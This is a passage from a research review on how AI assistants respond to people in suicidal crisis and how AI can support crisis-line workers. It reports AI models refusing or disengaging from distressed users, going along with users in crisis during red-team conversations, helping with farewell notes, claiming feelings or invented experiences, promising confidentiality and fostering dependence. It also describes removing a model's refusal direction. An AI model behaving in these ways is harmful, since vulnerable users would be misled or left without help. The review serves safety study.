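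The model's replies almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out, but only 14% invited the client to continue. For a client who mentioned past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh. The model became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on, so it was still detecting the danger. Someone who gets fewer invitations to talk the more they reveal may well feel that they have said too much. However, the study tested one model with five sequences of messages, and it could not show how a real user would react.

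### What drives refusal inside a model

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) looked inside AI models for the causes of refusal. They gave eight models real posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch. Refusals were common in only two small models, Phi-4-mini (21% to 28%, depending on the source of the posts) and Llama-3.1-8B (9.5% to 19%). But many of the replies that engaged were poor. An AI judge found at least one risky feature, such as overlooking what the person had said or giving wrong information, in 18% to 64% of replies to the r/SuicideWatch posts.

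As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a "refusal direction". The further a prompt's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. The researchers used no requests about suicide or self-harm to find the direction, yet it predicted which posts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse. These models seem to turn away some people in distress through the same mechanism that blocks harmful requests, although this doesn't prove that they mistake those people's posts for harmful requests.

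To test whether the direction causes refusals, the researchers removed it from the models' activations while the models were writing. If *h* is the model's activations and *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*, which have no component along *d*. The test posts included every one the model had originally refused. On the r/SuicideWatch posts in this set, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, but the share of its replies with a risky feature rose from 48.2% to 71.9%.

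Telling the models that an r/SuicideWatch post expressed suicidal thoughts made replies significantly riskier in four of the eight models and safer in none. On another set of posts, it raised the share of one model's replies that contained inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of these replies pointed people to irrelevant or unreliable support services.

Instructions from clinicians worked much better. They covered how to acknowledge what the person had written, check their immediate safety and help them find support. Risky replies became significantly less common in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often now refused less. The scoring may explain part of the gain, because the instructions and the judge's checklist probably favour similar behaviour. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that developers need to teach a model what to do in a crisis as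 well as stop it from refusing.

### What other tests count as a good reply

VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, rates chatbots on whether they detect the risk, confirm it, guide the person to human care, hold a supportive conversation and respect the limits of an AI. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, says that best practice includes asking at least one clear, direct question about suicide or safety when there are signs of risk, and addressing whatever stops the person from seeking help. A chatbot that only gives a phone number therefore falls short of VERA-MH's standard, which is closer to a prepared referral.

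This may explain some very low scores. Rein and colleagues report that a team led by Bentley tested ten general-purpose models with VERA-MH, and none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding people to human care. The models did best at detecting risk. VERA-MH uses different conversations, criteria and judges from DistressBench, so the similar results make it more likely that the weakness is in the models and not in DistressBench's design.

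SIM-VAIL tests whether a chatbot's replies make a particular person's problem worse. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes how researchers used it to test nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania or insecure attachment) and one of six intentions. The study found that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thinking. This approach could catch problems that a suicide test would miss, such as repeatedly reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

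Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and also examined what the assistant helped them do. Axios reports that leading models are now far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the person to seek support but also supplied the dangerous material, so they would pass a test that only checked for a hotline number.

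AI assistants often miss hints that a user is at risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests of six major models by the company Mpathic, with clinicians leading the design. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a similar result from the non-profit Common Sense Media, which tested chatbots in November 2025 on conversations with teenagers. The chatbots treated each message separately and missed warning signs that built up gradually. Common Sense Media rated the risk of using chatbots for teenagers' mental health support "unacceptable".

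### How much the scores can show

Most of these tests use invented users. In DistressBench, the user's next message is the same whatever the assistant says, so a reply can't calm the user, anger them or make them leave. VERA-MH's simulated users can respond to the chatbot, but clinicians gave them mixed ratings for realism. Transluce tried to make its test users more realistic with anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in their users' chats. Goel and colleagues used posts from real people, who had written them for other people rather than for an AI assistant.

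AI judges can apply these checklists about as consistently as clinicians can. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the DistressBench judges' agreement with individual clinicians averaged 0.73, while the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.64. For VERA-MH, the AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77.

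The checklists may not measure how good a reply is. Rein and colleagues asked the clinicians whether they would send each final reply to the user. Replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, but those they would not send still met 58.2%. The clinicians also hardly agreed about which replies to send. Clinicians may therefore not judge a model to be better than another just because it scores a few points higher.

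Longer replies score higher, partly because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The median reply from Muse Spark 1.2 was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may go too far, because a safety plan or a list of contacts takes space. The recognition-action gap barely changed with length, so short replies don't explain it. Although longer replies score higher, someone who writes two lines and gets 747 words back may feel less cared for, as texters did on Crisis Text Line when counsellors' messages were longer than theirs.

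Models also scored lower in conversations with several messages than in those with one (68.5% against 74.2%). The longer conversations may have been harder. Clinicians also rated individual turns, but they agreed so little that the researchers dropped those ratings. However, Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI has found that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to go along with the user in a crisis. This shows that long conversations can go badly wrong, but not how often they do for ordinary users. A three-message conversation also poorly represents a night spent writing to an assistant.

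The researchers tested the models through a developer service rather than in the apps most people use. The scores therefore leave out anything the apps add, such as Anthropic's crisis banner, and may understate how often users see a crisis line. The criteria also assume the person is in the United States.

### Do the tests reward what works on crisis lines?

On crisis lines, empathy, respect and collaborative problem solving were associated with better outcomes, and successful chats moved from listening to planning. The tests of AI assistants cover empathy and respect well, at least in the wording of a reply, and most models do well on them. But a judge who sees only the text can't tell whether the person felt understood. On phone lines, active listening techniques were not associated with better outcomes, so sympathetic phrases may raise an assistant's scores more than they should.

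Evaluations differ in how they treat asking a user directly about suicide. VERA-MH requires it when there are signs of risk. Judd and colleagues give credit for naming the danger, which an assistant can do without asking about it. DistressBench does not score asking as a separate dimension, but a clinician can include it in the criteria for a particular conversation.

Collaboration is even harder to score. DistressBench defines de-escalation as offering steps that could reduce distress, and a standard list of breathing exercises might meet that definition. Good crisis counsellors build the plan from the person's own answers. A model could raise its de-escalation score considerably without learning to work this way.

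None of the tests clearly rewards listening before planning. DistressBench can't measure whether an assistant listens first, because it scores only the final reply. In the 299 conversations with a single message, the assistant has to recognise the crisis, show compassion, give resources and offer a calming step in one reply. The reply to the mother scores 56% and counts towards the recognition-action gap, but it would be a reasonable start to a crisis chat. It responds to what she wrote, asks about suicide and leaves her room to answer. A reply that added a phone number and a breathing exercise could score 100% before she had said whether she was in danger.

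Training a model to score well on such conversations might therefore teach it to say everything at once. Rein and colleagues say that DistressBench is not meant for training. A better test would let the conversation continue and check whether the assistant had asked, listened and helped with a plan by the end. It would also have to penalise an assistant that waited too long when someone was in immediate danger.

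Researchers would still need to check that test against what happens to users. Assistants could ask users who agree to take part how distressed they are at the start and end of a conversation, as some crisis-line studies do. Outside researchers would need access to the results, but the conversations are too private to share freely. Participants at the March workshop suggested that a trusted third party could hold this data and make it available for research.

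## Can an AI assistant offer what a peer offers?

An AI assistant can offer part of what a peer offers. It answers every message, and readers in experiments often find its wording warmer than a person's. But it has never been through a crisis, needs nothing in return and can't make anyone a member of a group. People who feel like a burden have a strong reason to choose an assistant over a person, and they may also lose the most by doing so.

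### What peer support consists of

Peer support has at least six parts, which usually come together when the helper is a person.

| Part | What a peer can give | What an assistant can give |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A reply from someone who chose to read the message, if anyone does | An immediate reply to every message |
| Warmth in wording | Varies with the writer | Warm wording nearly every time |
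| Shared experience | Having lived through something similar | Other people's published accounts |
| Being known over time | Remembers the person and may notice an absence | Whatever its memory feature keeps |
| Mutual obligation | Has troubles too, and can accept help | Nothing, because it needs no help |
| Belonging to a group | A place among people with similar troubles | Directions to a group |

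Peer supporters tend to emphasise shared experience and mutuality. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists, who support others as part of their job, and 10 people who use such services. All came through one peer-run organisation in New Jersey. The specialists said they don't have a clinician's credentials, so people accept their guidance because of what they have lived through and how they treat others. One called lived experience "the differentiator between care work and clinical work".

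Experience also affects practical advice. The specialists pointed out that "get eight hours of sleep" is useless to someone who doesn't know where they will sleep tonight, and that a service in the next town is no help if no bus goes there. They expected an AI model to make such mistakes because it learns mostly from mainstream sources.

The workshops were about an AI tool for specialists to use with their clients, not a chatbot to replace the specialists. Half of the service users had never used generative AI, and the specialists have a stake in their own experience being seen as valuable. The specialists' accounts are good evidence of what peers believe they offer, but the workshops didn't measure how much each part of it helps.

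### GPT-4o's replies and those of r/SuicideWatch members

In their study of r/SuicideWatch, Shimgekar and colleagues also compared members' comments with AI replies. They sampled 2,000 of the posts they had collected and gave each one to GPT-4o three times. The first prompt contained only the post. The second added which part of the interpersonal theory the post seemed to express, and the third also described the qualities of a supportive reply.

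| Average for each reply | Members | GPT-4o, post only | GPT-4o, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 55 | 235 | 324 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 2.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Formality (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Similarity to the post | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Difference from the average reply | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Empathy score | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The researchers converted each text into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They measured similarity by how close each reply was to the post, and variety by how far each reply was from the average of all the replies.

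GPT-4o's replies stayed closer to the post than members' comments did, but a reply can score well on this by restating the post. GPT-4o's replies also resembled one another far more than members' comments did. Shimgekar and colleagues think members' comments vary because people draw on their own lives. Some of the variety is probably noise, since a short comment can easily go off topic.

Members' own stories were prominent in replies to the riskier posts. One commenter would not promise that things get better, and said only that their own life had improved since their last suicide attempt, which an assistant can't truthfully say. But shared experience can also lead a peer to confirm someone's despair, as when another commenter told a suicidal poster that life was not worth it.

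Two psychologists on the research team assessed 200 of GPT-4o's replies. They found that none was overtly harmful but many were impersonal. When people wrote that therapy had let them down, GPT-4o often recommended professional help without mentioning that experience. Some replies were little more than phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that".

The psychologists knew that AI had written the replies and did not assess members' comments in the same way, so their criticisms are useful but don't show that peers do better. The paper concludes that AI lacks the empathy of human responders, yet GPT-4o with full instructions had the same empathy score as the members. That score is a rough measure, because the software that produced it was trained on people's reactions to news stories.

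GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations behind today's assistants. Newer models may well write more varied and personal replies, but they still have no experience of their own to draw on. The comparison also leaves out the 19.5% of posts that received no comments, where the alternative to an impersonal reply was no public reply.

### Readers prefer AI replies to those of trained responders

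*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Five volunteers and GPT-4 each wrote replies to ten short personal stories, five happy and five sad. The researchers then showed 247 people one volunteer's reply and one of GPT-4's for every story.

On a five-point scale for compassion, the readers gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47. Readers who did not know who had written each reply preferred GPT-4's 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw accurate labels. GPT-4's lead in compassion was also smaller with labels, at 0.38 points rather than 0.83. In a final experiment with labels, readers also rated the AI replies as more understanding, validating and caring.

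A supplementary comparison casts doubt on how well these ratings measure skill in crisis work. Ovsyannikova and colleagues had earlier collected replies from ordinary people recruited online and kept those of the five most compassionate writers. Readers rated these replies no lower than the trained volunteers'. Crisis training teaches people to ask about suicide, notice changes during a call and work out a plan, and these skills are hard to show in a single written reply to a stranger's story. The volunteers also normally help people by phone.

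The readers were judging replies to someone else's troubles. They could judge whether a reply sounded kind, but not whether it would have helped the person in the story feel less alone, keep talking or call a friend. Someone who reads each reply once also has little chance to notice how alike the replies are, the pattern that *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) is named for.

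### The same words with an AI label

People who write to an assistant know that software is answering, so it matters whether knowing this changes how they feel about a reply. Several experiments have tested this by varying whether a reply was labelled as human or AI separately from who or what wrote it, though not with people in a suicidal crisis.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied people who received replies instead of onlookers. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat, with a label that could misstate which one wrote it. The AI replies made participants feel more heard than the human ones, but they felt less heard by any reply they believed AI had written. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so participants felt equally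 heard by AI and by people.

Other recent results are mixed. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used relationship advice that people or GPT-4 had written for a friend facing a break-up. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, labelling the advice as human or AI made no significant difference. Nearly a third of the participants failed to remember what they had been told about the author, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 others and showed the label on every page. In this second experiment, advice labelled as human scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. The true author made about twice as much difference. GPT-4's advice scored 4.05, and advice written by people scored 3.46.

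The label also affected how readers rated whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations", which is close to what peers offer. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.41, compared with 3.08 for advice labelled as AI. Who had actually written the text made no significant difference, so readers could apparently imagine a fellow sufferer behind GPT-4's words as easily as behind a person's, as long as they believed a person had written them. The researchers had selected the most human-sounding texts, and GPT-4 had been prompted to sound human, so ordinary chatbot replies might do worse.

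In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine painful events, such as a father's sudden death, and then pick a card from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". Each card carried a real reply from that source. In the last of the four studies, participants used events from their own lives instead. Across the studies, participants picked the human deck more often but rated the AI replies higher. They rated only the replies they had chosen, so the ratings compare the two sources less fairly than they would if replies had been assigned at random.

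People may prefer a human reply because they want someone to have taken the trouble to write it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), as described by Festor and colleagues, found that people would wait considerably longer for a person's reply even when they could have an AI reply at once. But in the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, the human replies had been written in advance, so participants could choose one without disturbing anyone, unlike someone deciding whether to wake a friend.

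### Claiming experiences it never had

An assistant could seem to share a person's experience by inventing a past. Language models learn from text in which many people describe their own lives, so they can easily produce a sentence like "I've been there too." The label experiments suggest that this claim could comfort someone who believed it.

The comfort of hearing that somebody else survived the same thing depends on the claim being true. It might get a person through the night, but if they later learn that the survivor never existed, they lose that reason for hope and have grounds to doubt everything else the assistant told them.

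There seems to be little direct research on how often assistants invent experiences or how users react. The nearest evidence is about invented feelings. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Of these participants, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 47.5% said an AI had claimed to have feelings or thoughts. Among those who had experienced such claims, about half said an AI should not make them, 30% said it depends on the situation, and 18.5% said it should.

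Participants also rated how important seven qualities were in an assistant. Honesty about uncertainty and limits came first, with an average of 4.46 out of 5, and emotional warmth came last with 3.99. They still considered warmth very important, but presumably few would want an assistant to lie in order to be warm.

An honest assistant can instead share a real person's account, like the first-person article that helped readers in one of the trials Spahn and colleagues reviewed. It can say who wrote the account and make clear that it has no experience of its own. Before sharing one, it should check that the account doesn't describe methods and ask whether the person wants to read it.

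### Being remembered, being useful and belonging

Memory is the part of peer support that assistants could improve most easily. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, one participant said that ChatGPT often forgets what they have told it, which makes them feel worse. Another complained of getting the same answers as before. Of all participants, 81.2% had received generic or repetitive replies, including ones that mostly restated what they had said, and those who received them more often reported more negative outcomes. GPT-4o's replies to r/SuicideWatch posts stayed close to what the posts said, and people may therefore welcome such replies less in the tenth conversation than in the first.

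Better memory means less privacy. In the New Jersey workshops, one service user was comfortable with a tool storing information for a short period but thought more than a year was too long. Memory is also only part of being known. A friend or a regular on a forum may notice that someone has gone quiet and write to them, whereas most assistants write only in reply to a message.

Mutual obligation is harder for an assistant to offer. Some forum members come partly to help others, but an assistant has no troubles that anyone could help with, and it would be lying if it pretended to have some.

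Some people come to an assistant to escape this obligation. One participant in Varadarajan and colleagues' study felt that other people would expect them to be useful in return for emotional support. An exchange without obligations could be a relief to someone who is exhausted, even if it gives them no chance to feel needed.

An assistant can't provide a group of peers either. It can tell someone that many others have had similar thoughts, but that person has to take its word for it, whereas members of a group such as the Human Line Project hear it from one another. The assistant can help more by finding a suitable group and explaining what happens at a first meeting.

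### Does it help not to burden anyone?

The most common reason Varadarajan and colleagues' participants gave for using AI was that they did not want to burden or worry another person (62.4%). Only 30.7% said they couldn't afford professional support, and 71.3% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

Not everyone who named burden lacked someone to talk to. Since 40.1% of participants said they had no one they trusted, at least 22% must have named burden without also giving that answer. The survey offered more answers about relationships than about access to care, which may exaggerate the importance of relationships as a group, but this imbalance doesn't explain why burden ranked first among the individual reasons.

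Confiding in an AI assistant may be better than confiding in nobody. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their emotions whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person. An assistant can also help people prepare to talk to someone else. A participant in Varadarajan and colleagues' study used AI to organise their thoughts before therapy, because otherwise they spent most of the session working out what the problem was.

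The argument against is that the relief doesn't test a person's belief that they are a burden. The interpersonal theory links this belief to suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley (2022) in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. Someone who takes every crisis to an assistant has fewer chances to discover this mistake.

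Zhao and Epley did not study suicidal crises, and the fear of telling someone is sometimes realistic. One survey participant worried about being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. Telling this person that others would be glad to help would not address that worry.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the assistant. The assistant gives a person somewhere to talk if they would otherwise have told nobody, but it may have taken a friend's place if they would have told that friend the following week.

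The death of Sophie Rottenberg shows how hard it can be to know which of these applies. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025. She had told her parents about anxiety and poor sleep, and later about depression, but they didn't know she was suicidal, and neither did her best friend or her therapist. Months after her death, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop in which ChatGPT had played a therapist called Harry.

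ChatGPT had recommended 988, but we don't know whether she contacted the line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, and the family knew her daughter far better than any outsider. But people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists before chatbots existed, and we can't tell from one case whom she would have told without the chatbot. The case does show that someone can describe suicidal thoughts to a chatbot for months, and get an answer every time, while nobody who could help in person knows about them.

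### Dependence and contact with other people

In Varadarajan and colleagues' study, 74.8% of participants found AI support helpful often or very often, and 3.0% found it harmful that often. People with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more harm and more reliance. The reliance questions covered needing AI to cope, finding it hard to cut down, worrying that it had become too important, and using it even when it interfered with sleep, work or relationships. Of all participants, 21.8% scored at or above the middle of the reliance scale.

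For 16.3% of participants (about 33 people), AI was their only mental health support. In this group, 70% had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the others. They were also more reliant on AI and more attached to it, but they did not use it more often and were no more distressed overall. Message counts would therefore be a poor way to identify people who have no other support.

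Reliance was higher among people whose AI acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking to it. These behaviours may create dependence, but people who already depend on an assistant may also prompt them by asking it to act as a therapist or promise secrecy. In either case, promising confidentiality is a problem if the company can read the conversation.

It is also unclear whether AI replaces human contact or fills a gap. In the survey, 81% of people outside professional care and 56% of those in it used AI in place of some support they would otherwise have sought. People in care also tended to say that AI supplemented the help they got from others, so one person can use it both ways. The results of *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* and Ajmani and colleagues' survey also differ on this question. One-time surveys can't show what respondents would have done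 without AI.

Individual accounts also differ. One participant in Varadarajan and colleagues' study described AI as a consistent resource that had not replaced other people. Another, aged 21, had tried to stop using it and suspected that their wish not to be a burden had been an excuse for pushing people away.

An assistant's suggestions may affect whether users turn to people they trust. Participants whose AI more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of saying they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support were not linked to contacting either a trusted person or a professional. The suggestion might not be the cause, because an assistant may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has just mentioned one. A trial could test this by having an assistant make the suggestion to a random half of consenting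 users, then asking all of them a few weeks later whom they had talked to and whether they still felt like a burden.

Varadarajan and colleagues advise developers not to let an assistant promise that it will always be there or claim that only it understands the user. They also recommend checking whether users can stop using the assistant when they want to and whether they keep up their other relationships. Time spent in the chat is a misleading measure of success, because someone who has started confiding in a friend may have less to write.

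## How can AI support human helpers without displacing them?

AI can bring urgent messages to human helpers sooner, and in experiments it has made their replies seem warmer. In these studies, researchers almost never asked people in crisis whether they were better off. The gains depend on having enough helpers, because a person still has to answer even when software reorders the queue or polishes the reply. In *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026) describe the extent of AI use on crisis lines as unknown and expect results from a review of it by winter 2027.

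### Ordering the queue

Many text services answer people in the order they arrive, so someone in immediate danger may wait behind people who are not. Triage software estimates how urgent each message is and moves the most urgent to the front. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports that Crisis Text Line used such software to cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3.

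When software moves one person up the queue, others wait longer. Suppose five people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every ten minutes. Moving the last person to the front cuts their wait from 50 minutes to 10 and adds 10 minutes for each of the other four, so the total wait stays the same. This is a good trade if the software picks the right person.

Swaminathan and colleagues built a system for a US telehealth provider whose patients sometimes messaged their clinicians in a crisis. The software searched each message for words and phrases on an expert-written list, and a statistical model then scored the messages that matched. Crisis specialists received the likely crises in a staff chat channel. In October 2022 the system caught about 97% of crisis messages, and about one alert in three was a false alarm. The median time for a specialist to see a crisis message was about 10 minutes,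 compared with an average of more than 9 hours before. A few very long waits can inflate an average, but the improvement is still large.

The word list missed phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Misses like these are the main danger of triage, because busy staff may assume that a message with no alert is safe. The telehealth provider reduced this risk by having people read the unflagged messages too.

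A tool that works in one place may do worse in another. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a 2026 review, covers five studies of software that sorts online posts, mostly about abuse. One classifier was less accurate on data from a new source, and the review found that researchers had rarely tried such tools in a live, staffed service. A crisis line should test a triage tool on its own messages before relying on it.

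### Finding posts that nobody has answered

Software can also track who is still waiting for a reply on a forum. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) describes adding a to-do list to the forum of ReachOut, an Australian mental health service for young people. The software labels each post green, amber, red or crisis, and lists the amber, red and crisis posts that no moderator has answered. Moderators can leave green posts to other members and give members a chance to answer amber ones first. They answer red and crisis posts as soon as possible.

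The median time before a moderator replied to a crisis post fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 29 minutes. But new volunteers joined during the same period, and the number of moderators online was the strongest predictor of reply speed. Milne and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the software itself helped speed up replies to crisis posts, saying in the abstract that it didn't and in the results that it did.

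The share of crisis posts that got a moderator's reply barely changed, from 80.6% to 81.6%. The study did not count replies from members or trainee moderators, who may have answered some of the other posts. The system seems to have helped moderators respond sooner to posts they would have answered anyway.

The software was good at separating posts that needed a moderator from those that didn't, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored only 0.60 at picking out urgent posts. Milne and colleagues warn that moderators who rely on the list of flagged posts may stop looking elsewhere, which would make any post the software missed even less likely to get an answer. They therefore set the software to flag too many posts rather than too few, and let members add posts to the list.

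### Suggesting what to write: the HAILEY trial

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Sharma, Lin and colleagues ran an early experiment with AI writing help, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022). They recruited 300 peer supporters from TalkLife, who each replied to ten real posts after a short lesson on empathy. The researchers randomly assigned them either to write alone or to have the option of asking an AI tool called HAILEY for suggestions.

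HAILEY suggested edits to what the supporter had written. If someone posted about an increasingly stressful job and the supporter typed "Don't worry! I'm there for you", HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and asking whether the person had talked to their boss. The supporter could accept a suggestion, reword it or ignore it.

A program then scored the empathy of each reply from 0 to 6.

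| Supporters | Average without AI | Average with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.48 | 1.77 | 19.6% |
| Those who found the writing hard | 1.25 | 1.74 | 38.9% |
| Those who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 | 11.9% |

With HAILEY, people who struggled to write did almost as well as everyone else. Sharma and colleagues asked about difficulty only after the task, so using the tool could have affected who reported it. But they asked about experience beforehand and found a similar pattern, with a gain of 33.7% among people new to peer support and 12.5% among the rest.

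The overall gain is only 0.29 points on a scale where both groups scored low. When other TalkLife users compared the replies, they preferred the AI-assisted ones 46.9% of the time and the unassisted ones 37.4%, and rated the rest as equal. This more modest result is probably the better guide, because the same research group developed both the scoring program and the model behind the suggestions.

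The trial left out posts about suicide and self-harm, and the people seeking support did not rate the replies. It shows that AI can help peers sound more empathic when responding to everyday distress, but it can't show whether anyone felt better.

One participant complained that the suggestions "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A supporter who accepted such a suggestion would be claiming an experience they never had. The reader would have little reason to doubt it, because it came from a real peer.

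### Learning from a community's votes

*LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing assistant with two parts, one that drafts a reply and one that revises a reply somebody has already written. To train the drafting model, the researchers collected more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch. They first trained a small open model to imitate popular comments, then showed it pairs of replies to the same post and trained it to favour the one with many more votes. In a final round, they trained it on ratings from paid participants.

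Votes are an easy way to learn what a community values, but they come mostly from bystanders. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may vote for what feels good to onlookers instead of what helps the person in distress.

The revising model learned from edits by GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model, rather than from votes. The researchers had told GPT-5-nano to avoid recommending crisis hotlines. Leaving out hotlines may help replies sound like a peer's, but a forum for suicidal people would then need another way to alert the person writing the reply that someone needs urgent help.

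Participants preferred the revised reply to the original in 82% of 211 comparisons. However, they rated the revisions only 2.67 out of 5 for keeping the writer's style and 2.89 for keeping the content. In a separate analysis, the average reply grew from 33 words to 112. A peer who accepts such a revision may post a reply that onlookers like better but that no longer has the peer's own voice. If many members did this, replies could lose the variety and personal detail that distinguish them from a chatbot's.

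### Who decides what good support is?

A writing aid needs a standard of good support, but peers and professionals don't always agree on one. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) had 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore chat with a simulated client while an AI model suggested replies. Nine used the suggestions, usually after rewording them. Six mental health professionals then reviewed recordings of the chats.

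Several supporters said they had avoided giving advice, but the professionals repeatedly saw them give it too early. One supporter wanted the client to feel that they were "in it together", but the professional who reviewed her chat thought it resembled coaching. More seriously, some supporters moved towards solutions without exploring possible signs of danger, such as the client's wish to "escape from all these".

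Other disagreements were about what peer support is for. A professional objected when a supporter wrote "I am just like you too", although shared experience is much of what a peer has to offer. Sim and colleagues don't treat the professionals' view as the correct one. Only one professional reviewed each chat, so the study can't show how much the professionals would have agreed with one another.

A sensible division would have the tool flag possible danger signs and leave the style to the peer supporter. Some suggestions also came too late, after the supporter had already replied, and reading three options takes attention away from the person in distress.

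### Practising with simulated callers

New counsellors need to practise before they talk to anyone in danger, and role-plays take up a lot of staff time. The Trevor Project, a US crisis service for LGBTQ young people, introduced a simulator in 2021 so that trainees could practise alone. Nearly 70% of the service's digital counsellors volunteered at night or on weekends, so they needed training outside office hours (The Next Web, 2021). Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis* describes the first simulated caller, Riley, who is struggling to come out as genderqueer. A second, Drew, has a different history and level of risk. The Trevor Project (2021) also kept its role-plays with staff, and it promises that everyone who contacts the service will reach a human.

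Two former Trevor Project executives founded ReflexAI in 2022 to sell similar tools. *Can AI Train Crisis Counselors?* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Dorison, as saying that more than 20 centres in the 988 network use its tools. Trainees at the Veterans Crisis Line complete about 16 simulations, and some simulated callers are reluctant to talk.

The main evidence for ReflexAI's simulator comes from the company. Its *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* (2025) covers 174 counsellors at a centre in Washington State. Those who completed at least eight simulations got the top overall rating in 17% more conversations than those who completed fewer than four. Those who completed four to seven got it in 5% more.

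The counsellors were not randomly assigned extra practice, so the keenest may have done the most. Those who joined after the simulator arrived may also have had more practice and newer training of other kinds. ReflexAI's own software rated the conversations, so independent evidence is more important.

Independent evidence suggests that trainees learn more from practice with feedback than from practice alone. In a randomised experiment, 94 novice counsellors practised with an AI patient, and half of them also got AI feedback. The group with feedback became better at reflecting what the patient said and asking questions. The group without it did not improve, and its empathy got worse. The experiment measured performance only with simulated patients, so it doesn't show how trainees would do with real callers.

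A simulated caller can also be too easy to help. The professionals in the Singapore study said the client was "too perfect" and calmed down implausibly quickly, and one noted that it became "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. Trainees who practise only on such clients may be unprepared for someone who rejects every suggestion or stops replying. Simulators are still a reasonable first stage because a trainee's mistakes can't hurt anybody, but trainees also need role-plays with people and supervised shifts.

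### Reviewing every conversation

Dorison told Hepburn that supervisors at 988 centres can review only about 3% of conversations by hand. The counsellors in ReflexAI's study had about 241 conversations each, so at that rate a supervisor would review roughly seven per counsellor. Software can grade all 241 against the centre's standards. For example, it might give credit for "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" but not for "You wouldn't think about trying to kill yourself, right?", which pushes the caller towards answering no.

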